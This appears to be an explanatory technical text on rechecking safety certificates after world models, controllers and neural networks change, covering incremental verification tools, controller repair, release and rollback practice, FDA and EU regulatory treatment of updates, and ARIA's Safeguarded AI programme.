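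When the world changes suddenly, engineers can discard the old data and start a new confidence sequence. Each new sequence could give a false bound, so it needs its own share of the error budget d. Engineers can assign 6d/(π²k²) to the kth sequence, which divides the budget among changes in the world rather than among all revisions of the estimates.

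## Rechecking neural networks after their weights change

When new data change a Markov chain, engineers can see which probabilities changed and which states depend on them. Retraining a neural network usually changes weights in many layers, and almost every output depends on almost every weight, so retraining seldom leaves any part of the network unaffected. Methods for rechecking networks therefore reuse something else from the old proof, such as how it divided the problem into cases.

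*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* describes two events that can invalidate an earlier proof about a driving network. Engineers may fine-tune the weights, or the car may meet inputs outside the range the proof covered.

### World model, controller or certificate

A network can play three roles in the step condition B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x), and a weight change affects the proof differently in each:

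- If the network is the world model, new weights are a revision. The old proof still applies if the new predictions stay within the certified family or pass the slack test.
- If the network is the controller, new weights are a retrained policy, which can break the step condition even if the world model has not changed.
- If the network is the certificate, new weights define a different function B. The machine behaves as it did before, and the old B still proves whatever it proved.

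If a new controller or certificate fails its recheck, engineers can go back to the old weights and proof. They cannot do this with a world model, because the data have shown that its old predictions were wrong.

The verifier's task has the same form in all three roles. Engineers can often chain the networks into one that outputs λB(x) − B(f(x)), and the verifier must show that this output is nonnegative for every input x in a given region.

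### Bounding and splitting

Most of the methods below assume ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verification is difficult because a verifier checking a whole region of inputs may be unable to determine which case applies to a neuron.

Suppose a drone is up to one metre to the left or right of its planned path, so its offset x lies between −1 and 1. A network sets the speed at which it returns, which must not exceed 1.5 m/s. One neuron outputs x if x is positive, another outputs −x if −x is positive, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get the speed. Each neuron can output at most 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2 m/s, which is too high to prove that the speed stays within the limit.

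The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to be on at once, which never happens. A branch-and-bound verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of the first neuron's input. The second neuron outputs 0 when x is at least zero, the first outputs 0 when x is negative, and the speed is at most 1 in both cases. The proof takes three bounds, one for the whole problem and one for each case.

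The verifier keeps splitting cases until every bound is good enough or it finds a real violation. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so the choice of neuron to split greatly affects the running time.

### Reusing the tree of splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN that saves the tree of splits made while verifying the old network. For a new network with the same architecture, IVAN starts from the leaves of this tree, which are the cases where the earlier verification stopped splitting. It computes a new bound for each leaf and splits further only where the bound is too loose.

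In the worked example, the old tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. Verifying the new network from scratch requires computing nine bounds, while starting from the leaves requires five. A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so this step alone avoids just under half the bound computations if the new network needs the same tree.

IVAN saves more by removing splits that barely improved the bound. It measures each split by the improvement in the worse of its two cases. If that improvement was below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the subtree of the case whose bound was closer to the original bound. In the example, this leaves three bounds. When IVAN has to split further, it also gives priority to neurons that worked well on the old network.

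A badly chosen split cannot make the new proof unsound. Whatever the weights are, a neuron's input is either negative or not, so the two cases together cover everything the original problem covered. This remains true after IVAN deletes some splits, because each remaining split keeps both its cases. The verifier also computes a new bound for every leaf using the new network. The old tree only guides the choice of splits, and a poor choice gives the verifier more cases to handle.

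Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is enough if the change is small and confined to the last layer. This applies the slack test to weights instead of states. Suppose the worst leaf meets its condition by a margin of 0.5, the property depends on a single output, and the vector entering the last layer never has a length above 10. The proof then still holds after any change to the last layer's weights for which the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most 0.5/10 = 0.05.

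### How much time the old tree saves

The main tests of IVAN used networks compressed by rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. For classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the verifier had to prove that slight changes to an image would not change the answer. IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch after 16-bit rounding, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights more. For small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it was 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding.

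IVAN helped most on hard problems. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds, because IVAN cut a tree of 345 nodes down to 14 leaves. It was sometimes slightly slower on easy problems, but these took little time anyway.

New data might change a world model more than rounding does. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by up to a given percentage. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to verifying from scratch, so a value below 1 means that reusing the old tree made verification slower.

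| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At a speedup of 0.57, verification with the old tree takes about 1.75 times as long as verification without it. Engineers who need an answer by a deadline could run both in parallel and use whichever finishes first. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method that also estimates how much further each old case needs splitting.

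None of these tests involved retraining a network on new data. Retraining might change the weights less evenly than random noise does, so the table is only a rough guide to how IVAN would perform after a revision.

### Moving proof templates to a new network

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, an earlier tool that works with verifiers that don't split the problem into subproblems. These verifiers are faster but may fail to prove a property that is true. They start from a region of inputs and compute, for each layer in turn, a shape that contains every value the neurons could take.

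FANC stores templates, which are regions of values at an intermediate layer. A template is valid if the verifier can show that every value inside it leads to an acceptable output. For a new check, the verifier computes a shape containing all the values the network can produce at that layer. If the shape fits inside a valid template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

Reusing a template after a weight change is sound if the new network's later layers still map the template to acceptable outputs and the shape computed by its earlier layers lies inside the template. FANC checks both conditions. If a template placed after the fourth of ten layers covers three questions, FANC analyzes six layers for the template and four for each question, or 18 in total instead of 30. If a shape doesn't fit inside the template, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

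On networks with rounded weights, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary verifier, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On networks with 10 to 90 per cent of their weights removed, the median speedup was 1.48 times.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates are worth using. They kept the network fixed and varied the questions, but the arithmetic is similar when the weights change. The share of work saved is the share of questions that fit a template times the share of layers skipped, minus the work of making and searching the templates. If 80 per cent of questions fit a template after layer 3 of a seven-layer network, the saving is 0.8 × 4/7, or 46 per cent, before subtracting that extra work. On some networks almost no questions fitted, and templates made verification up to 14 per cent slower. Networks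 trained to be provably robust usually did better, because different questions tend to produce similar shapes inside them. Das and colleagues try 200 sample questions first and don't use templates if too few fit.

### Conflicts hold only for the same network

The verifier can also save what it proves about a safe split. In the drone example, it proved that the speed cannot exceed 1.5 m/s when the first neuron is on, and proved the same for when that neuron is off. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conflict" for a combination of neuron states in which no violation can occur. It proves that a conflict still holds for the same network when a new query covers a smaller region of inputs or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. For offsets between −0.5 and 0.5, the drone's two conflicts immediately rule out a violation.

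Conflicts may become false when the weights change, so a verifier can safely reuse its old list of cases on a new network, but not its old conclusions about them. Suppose retraining adds 1 to the input of each of the drone's neurons. They now output x + 1 and 1 − x, so the speed is 2 m/s at every offset. A verifier that kept the two old conflicts would approve this network without calculating anything. IVAN would compute new bounds for the two old cases. Because these exceed 1.5, it would keep searching and find the violation.

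Conflicts can still speed up the work within a single recheck. When a question takes too long, a common remedy is to cut the input region in half and verify each half separately. Each half is a narrower question, so the conflicts found in the failed attempt still apply. Elsaleh and colleagues reused conflicts this way on 491 questions from training a neural certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The average time fell from 84 seconds to 44, and the verifier solved all 491 questions instead of 489. Reusing conflicts also made a search for the largest image change that a digit classifier can tolerate 1.35 times as fast. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also reuses work between successive questions about one network, but saves the leaves of the tree, as IVAN does.

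### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Engineers can avoid rechecking after each update if they certify a whole region of weights beforehand and keep every update inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of possible weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

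E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and φ measures how badly a network with weights θ′ does on that example. E is the average over a fixed distribution of data. If φ counts errors and δ is 0.1, every network in T is right at least 90 per cent of the time on that data.

The simplest domain is a box, which gives each weight its own interval. Engineers can train the network on any data with any algorithm, then project the result onto the box by moving each weight that has left its interval to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.40 to 0.55 and training changes the weight to 0.58, projection sets it to 0.55.

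When the network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own domain, and later updates must stay in the intersection of all the domains. If the second task's domain allows the same weight to range from 0.48 to 0.60, only 0.48 to 0.55 remains. The intersection is never empty, because the current weights always belong to every domain so far, but it can become too small for the network to learn anything new.

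To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeatedly adjust the intervals and compute a worst case for each example. They do this by passing the intervals of all the weights through the network at once, which takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. They then add a margin to account for the limited number of examples. With 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points, so certifying 90 per cent accuracy requires a worst case of at least 91.5 per cent on the sample. The examples for this final check should be different from those used to find the box, or the result may be too optimistic.

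### Average accuracy is weaker than safety

A locally invariant domain guarantees average performance on a fixed data distribution. This is much weaker than a barrier certificate, which covers every state the system can reach. For example, a network that decides ten times a second whether the cart has room to accelerate, and is right 99 per cent of the time, still makes an average of one wrong decision every ten seconds. All of these mistakes may occur in the few situations where the cart is close to the wall.

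The domain preserves accuracy on old data, but world models are often revised because the old data no longer describe the world. If the cart's brakes have weakened from 5 to 4 m/s², a domain that forces the network to keep predicting 5 makes the model more dangerous. Engineers would first have to remove the outdated examples from the distribution and compute a new domain.

The definition of φ is general, so engineers could in principle require a barrier condition at every state instead of an average over examples. The verifier would then have to bound the network over a region of states and a region of weights at once, which would loosen the bounds.

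Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of network. A small digit classifier learned five tasks in sequence. A larger image classifier, ResNet18, did the same, but after the first task only its last layer could change. The third kind was a single layer trained on the outputs of commercial language models to detect hate speech or judge the sentiment of a text, then updated for other data sets or languages. The method often matched established ways of preventing a network from forgetting old tasks, and gave useful lower limits on accuracy for the original task.

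However, the guarantee can leave the network little freedom to learn. In one test with digits, the largest box found allowed only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. Using a sample of data from that task to decide which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73 per cent, but results varied widely between runs. Engineers can have such a sample only if they know roughly what the next revision will be about.

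### Repairing a controller where verification failed

If a controller fails its recheck, engineers can retrain it and check it again, but retraining may introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of the controller that caused the failure. This is similar to repairing a barrier certificate locally after a new obstacle appears.

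Their controllers are networks of small lookup tables. Training works much as it does for ordinary networks, but the result divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and picks one action for each. ReachECO then alternates between verification and repair:

1. It computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach, one control step at a time.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, it looks for another action in that cell that would keep the system safe.
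3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. It chooses new actions that satisfy all the repairs found so far, staying close to the old controller, and resumes verification from the earliest step affected.

The search has to go back because the mistake often happens well before the accident. Suppose the cart's controller starts to brake 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and a revision lowers b from 5 to 4. The cart now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the search has to reach cells at least that far from the wall and make the cart brake there.

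Two cells may also need incompatible repairs, or two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO then goes further back, and returns "unknown" if that fails. Any controller it returns has passed verification, either for a fixed number of steps or for all future time.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair five cruise controllers that must keep a car from hitting the one in front. Given only the definition of a collision, and with full braking as the only repair action, ReachECO took 19 seconds on average and changed 13 per cent of the cells. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent. A method that used the same information but retrained the controllers on their failures took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent.

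As with a warm start, engineers can reuse the old list of unrecoverable states when a revision makes the modeled brakes weaker. If the revision makes them stronger, the old list would be too cautious because some of those states would now be recoverable.

In another test, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. Those cells may contain a rare danger that sampling missed, or the verification boxes may have included states the car cannot reach.

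The experiments repaired newly trained controllers and did not change the dynamics, although the verification step could use revised equations. The systems tested had few state variables. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge, because verification and the search for repairs both require more computation for them.

### How large the networks are

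The networks in the IVAN tests had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, and those Das and colleagues used to evaluate their tool had between 1,400 and 8,448. One of Das and colleagues' networks, with nine layers of 500 neurons, has roughly 3.5 million weights when it takes small colour photographs as input. Genie, a world model for generating playable video that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, has 11 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many.

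Making verification two or four times as fast does little to close this gap. Elsaleh and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the number of cases to check. Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons works when the input is a few state variables, but not when it is an image with thousands of pixels. Bounds that avoid splitting become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this to affect early layers most, so in a deep network their method may leave those layers almost no room to change.

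A certified system may not need a large network. The aircraft networks in the IVAN tests had only 300 neurons, and a network that just corrects the cart's braking equation could be smaller. If a certificate network is too large to verify in full, a monitor can check it while the system runs, covering only the states the system is about to reach.

Freezing most of a large network and updating only the last layer makes average accuracy easy to certify. Engineers run the frozen part once on each example, store its outputs, and then verify only the last layer after each update. This made the tests with commercial language models possible. A proof of safety at every state would require bounds on the frozen part over whole regions of inputs, and those bounds are harder to compute for larger networks.

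## Releasing the revised model, policy and certificate

Once a recheck succeeds, engineers have to install the result, often on a machine that is already in service. Several parts of the machine depend on the world model: the policy, the model monitor, the safety filter that can overrule the policy, and the fallback controller. The certificate covers only the combination of parts that the engineers checked. In robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish validating new network weights, releasing them, and activating them on a robot. A careful release goes through these steps in order:

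1. Freeze the revised model. If its estimates keep changing during the recheck, the certificate may describe a model that the machine never uses.
2. Record the data and assumptions behind it, including the conditions of each test and the policy in control at the time. Someone can then find out later whether, say, every brake test took place on a dry track.
3. Recheck the certificate against the frozen model, and charge any new statistical bounds to the error budget.
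4. Test the policy together with its monitor and fallback, on the hardware that will run them. If the proof assumes that the fallback takes over within 0.1 seconds but the test shows 0.3, a cart moving at 10 m/s needs 2 metres more than the certificate allows for.
5. Confirm that the machine's current state lies in the new safe set.
6. Switch all the parts at once, between two control steps.

Data continue to arrive during the recheck, so engineers should compare the new data with the frozen model before activation. If the model assumes a braking rate of at least 4 m/s² and a test during that time measures 3.8 m/s², they have to cancel the release and revise the model again.

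For step 4, engineers also need to decide which earlier version to compare the new one with. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends comparing it with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose a patient monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies, and an update passes if it loses no more than one percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the last version, ten updates could lower the figure to 85 per cent without failing a test. The slack test has the same weakness when engineers measure each revision from the previous one.

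### When the versions do not match

Suppose a revision lowers the cart's braking rate b from 5 to 4 m/s², and the engineers install the new policy but forget to update the safety filter. At 10 m/s, the new policy starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall, so the cart is safe as long as the policy works. If the policy fails and the cart keeps cruising, the old filter intervenes only at 10 metres, which is too late for the weaker brakes. Ordinary test runs would not reveal the mistake, because the filter never intervenes in them.

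An old model monitor causes the opposite problem. It still checks that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², so it raises an alarm whenever the cart brakes fully, even though the new policy and the new model are both correct.

Mismatches are also possible when the brakes turn out to be better than expected. If a revision raises b from 5 to 6, the new filter can wait until the cart is 8.3 metres from the wall before it hands over to the fallback. But an old fallback that applies only 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so the cart hits the wall. Either filter would have been safe with the fallback from its own version.

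Switching everything at once is harder when the parts belong to different companies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using stricter alarm thresholds for those with a high risk score. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may now perform worse, although it hasn't changed, because its vendor validated it with the old scores.

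### When the new safe set excludes the current state

The new policy may take over only from a state in the new safe set, as with any return of control from the fallback. Suppose the cart is 13 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the new version uses the cautious value b = 3.5. The new rule requires 14.3 metres at that speed, so the new policy cannot take over yet.

The engineers should leave the fallback in control and let it brake. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the cart slows to 5.3 m/s over the next 9 metres. It then has 4 metres left, which is the distance the new rule requires at that speed, so the new policy can take over. If the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the cart was already too close to stop.

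The state also changes while the machine is checking it. A cart moving at 10 m/s towards a wall 14 metres away satisfies the rule for b = 4. If the check and the switch take 0.2 seconds, the new policy takes over when the cart is 12 metres from the wall, where the rule no longer holds. The check therefore has to use the state expected when the switch happens.

Activating a new version is much easier while the cart is standing still, because the required distance is then zero for every value of b. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider similar arrangements, such as installing an update automatically when nobody is using the device. It also asks how they will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after the update.

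### Rolling back to an earlier version

FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. Rolling back is a standard remedy for ordinary software, but after a model revision the previous version may be more dangerous than the faulty new one.

Suppose the brakes have weakened to 4 m/s² and the new policy for b = 4 sometimes freezes. If the engineers restore the whole previous version, the policy and filter will both assume b = 5, and the cart can hit the wall even when the software works as designed. They could instead restore only the old policy and keep the new model, filter and fallback. The filter would then override the old policy whenever that policy brakes too late. The engineers also need to check this combination, preferably before the release, so that it is ready when something goes wrong.

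Restoring the previous model makes sense if the revision was a mistake. Even then, the machine may be in a state that the old certificate does not cover. Suppose a revision raised b to 6, and when the cart is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, engineers discover that the true value is 5. The old rule requires 10 metres at that speed, so even if the cart returns to the old rule and brakes immediately, it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. To keep rollback possible, engineers could make the new version stay inside the old safe set for a trial period. If the revision only shrinks the safe set, the new version stays inside the old one automatically.

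### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a product that will change later. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. The plan has three parts:

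- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and states whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

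If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and abandon the change. FDA allows another test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this condition, a manufacturer could repeat a test until it passed by luck. The agency also wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data, and asks how they will avoid bias if they reuse test data.

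The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, such as software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software detects almost as many real emergencies as the original device. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the software can also predict instability. Advertising this ability would require a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

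A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer carries it out differently. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, so this change also requires a new submission. Departing from an approved plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

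Plans must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA recommends that they contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. A change to the plan itself usually needs a new submission.

These details come from the December 2024 guidance. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and describes the same three parts. Other countries may also adopt such plans. On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which outlines how agencies may adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Later that month, FDA (2026) asked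 for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed.

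The Act states that changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. The more changes that assessment covers, the less often the provider will need another one. Schnurr calls how much to cover a strategic choice for providers.

| | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Medical devices with AI functions | High-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software and some medical devices |
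| What the developer sets out in advance | Specific changes, methods, pass marks and combined risks | Changes to the system and its performance, in the initial assessment and technical documentation |
| What falls outside | A change missing from the plan, or one made by a different method | An unplanned change that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose |
| Usual consequence | New submission before the change | New conformity assessment |
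| Status in late 2026 | Law in force since 2022, with non-binding guidance | Adopted law, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply |

The boundary is less clear in the EU than in the US examples. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose approved system ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Using the system to assess employees for promotion as well, and adding analysis of video recordings, would probably be a substantial modification that gives the retailer the legal duties of a provider. It is uncertain whether routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, which might change the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups, would also be a substantial modification.

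*Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, cites delays in technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. According to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the political agreement behind that law, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

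In a second assessment, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. As with incremental verification, skipping this work is safe only if they know which aspects are unaffected.

### How approval differs from a certificate for a model family

A change control plan, like a certificate for a model family, defines a range of future versions in advance and requires no new approval within that range. But a family certificate already covers every model in its range, whereas under a change control plan the regulator approves a method for testing future versions, and the manufacturer still has to build and test each one.

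Those tests cover only a sample of situations. If a device completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But regulators also examine things that a proof about a world model leaves out, such as whether the data represent the patients and whether users understand the update. A manufacturer could combine the two approaches by making a successful recheck of the certificate one of the acceptance criteria in its protocol.

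Systems that each stay within their own plan can still be unsafe when combined. In Schnurr's hospital, the update to the risk scores was within its plan, but the ward system depended on an assumption about the scores that the plan did not protect. For a family certificate, the family would have to describe the behaviour of both systems together.

### Safety cases updated in operation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A formal certificate can be part of it, along with tests and the reasons for trusting the world model. To keep a safety case up to date, engineers can link each claim to something they measure in service and decide in advance what will trigger a review. For the cart, this might look as follows:

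| Claim | Evidence | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests | A result below 4.2 m/s², or new brake parts |
| The policy is safe in the world model | Certificate | A change to the model, policy or filter |
| The fallback takes over within 0.1 seconds | Timing tests | A slower takeover, or new hardware |
| The track is level | Survey | A move to another site |

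The trigger for the brakes is above 4 m/s² because a review takes time. If the brakes lose 0.1 m/s² a month and a review takes two months, engineers have to start it at 4.2 m/s² to finish before the claim becomes false. Accidents and near misses should also trigger a review. The FDA's questions for device manufacturers suggest other triggers, such as more adverse events than with earlier versions, or a group of patients not previously known to be at high risk.

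Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may contain different assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk, and that keeping them consistent becomes harder as systems adapt. Zou proposes structural causal world models to support safety reasoning throughout a system's life, but does not report any use of them in service. A simpler precaution is to store each assumption, such as the value of b, in one versioned record that engineers use for the model, the monitor and the safety case.

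## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes certificates for AI systems much more capable than a train controller, and these systems' world models would have to cover far more than brakes and obstacles. If a hospital let an AI agent order its medicines, schedule deliveries and write to suppliers, the agent's world model would have to describe stock levels, delivery times, side effects, and how staff and suppliers react to messages. New data about all of these would arrive every day.

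### What the proposal says about model error

Supporters of the proposal accept that the world model will contain errors. They point out that cryptographers, and engineers who verify aircraft controllers, also get useful guarantees without a fully accurate model. They suggest monitoring the AI's environment during operation for signs that the model is wrong. If such signs appear, the AI would move to a safe mode in which people can switch it off. They would also prefer to avoid modelling human behaviour, but much of the hospital agent's job is dealing with people.

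*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes how a team would build and revise such a model. It is the original plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In this plan, AI models talk to scientists, read papers and data, and propose patches to the world model. Other AI models propose patches to the specification after people have discussed the risks and benefits. Humans review every patch. An AI then searches for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit for every starting condition in a plausible family. The system goes into service only if a formally verified program accepts the proof.

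Engineers have built several of these parts for small systems. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, for example, had both a monitor for model error and a safe controller. For general-purpose AI, the complete scheme is still a proposal. Even the safe mode would be hard to design for the hospital agent, because the hospital would run out of medicines if the agent stopped ordering them.

### ARIA's present aims

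In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), ARIA asked researchers for "version control" of world models, specifications and proofs, meaning a mathematical theory of incremental updates to them. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it did so because AI was improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without special training. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and now funds eight cybersecurity projects. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, these range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

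The current plan, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, dates from May 2026. It aims for an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce formally verified software and models, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Several of the planned features concern revision:

- The database would check new facts incrementally, so that adding one does not force a recheck of everything.
- When two edits conflict, the software would identify the constraint they violate.
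- The database would store neural certificates next to the world models they certify, and return counterexamples when a certificate fails.
- A monitor would compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs.

Ammann also mentions systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. These are all aims, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on related theory, including an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents.

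The revision problem is much easier in cybersecurity. Engineers write the program they verify, so most changes to the model are recorded edits, whereas a grid operator learns about changes from surprising data. Verification also has a record of success in this field. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) argues that such proofs remove whole classes of flaws at once. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can verify software on a large scale, but would provide little evidence about keeping a certificate valid when the physical or social world changes.

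### Many revisions at once

Suppose each quantity in a world model has a 0.1 per cent chance per week of leaving the range that its certificate covers. If the cart's braking rate is the only such quantity, engineers need a recheck about once every 19 years. If the hospital agent's model has 10,000 of them, about ten leave their ranges every week.

Incremental verification helps only if each change affects a small part of the proof, which is unlikely in the hospital model. A shortage raises prices, prices change what the agent orders, and orders change the stock. In a probabilistic model, states linked by such a loop belong to one strongly connected component, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues' method would have to recompute all of them after any change. The same dependencies would limit Ammann's incremental database, although it could still save work on parts of the model that are separate.

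The statistics are less of an obstacle. With Hoeffding intervals, dividing a 1 per cent error budget equally among 10,000 quantities requires only about 2.7 times as much data for each quantity as using the whole budget for one.

### Concepts the specification does not mention

Suppose the hospital agent's specification requires that no patient receive more than the maximum dose and that no essential medicine run out. New data then show that one supplier's tablets contain a dye to which some patients are allergic. The engineers add the dye to the world model and repeat the proof. The proof succeeds because the agent still stays within the dose limits and keeps essential medicines in stock, but it may be ordering tablets that harm patients.

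A recheck would expose the danger for the cart on a slope, because the specification already rules out hitting the wall. In the dye case, the specification is incomplete. The old list of unsafe states covers only the old variables, x, so the verifier accepts every value of the new variable, z.

If engineers treated every state as unsafe until someone classified the new variable, no policy would pass in the meantime, and the agent would have to stop whenever the model gained a concept.

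A better precaution is to write the specification in terms of outcomes instead of causes. If the specification had prohibited serious harm to patients, and the revised model linked the dye to allergic reactions, the recheck would have failed, as it should. Dalrymple's example specification takes this approach, allowing the AI at most a one in 10,000 probability of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This still requires a definition of harm, and a revision may reveal a kind of harm that the definition omits, such as outsiders inferring a patient's diagnosis from letters to suppliers.

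Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. As part of the argument, Young proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness is a less serious obstacle than an incomplete specification. Checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still solve many useful cases, but more computation does not help a verifier check for a harm that nobody has specified.

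### When the recheck is too slow

If engineers freeze the model, spend two days rechecking it and then start again with the latest data, the certified model will be two to four days out of date. Whether this is acceptable depends on how quickly the world can become dangerous.

Like the cart, the agent can continue, contract, hand over or stop. Contraction might mean ordering only familiar products from familiar suppliers in the usual quantities, while staff approve everything else. This would be a reasonable response if a new product were found to contain a dye, but it would not help if the revision concerned the familiar suppliers, for instance if one of them had started shipping contaminated medicine.

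Human review may take longer than the proof. If AI models propose 2,000 patches a week and each takes ten minutes to review, the hospital needs more than eight full-time reviewers. Ammann expects this workload to grow because, as AI takes over the search for proofs, the result increasingly depends on specifications and assumptions that humans have to audit. Part of the programme therefore aims to help a small team oversee many AI agents.

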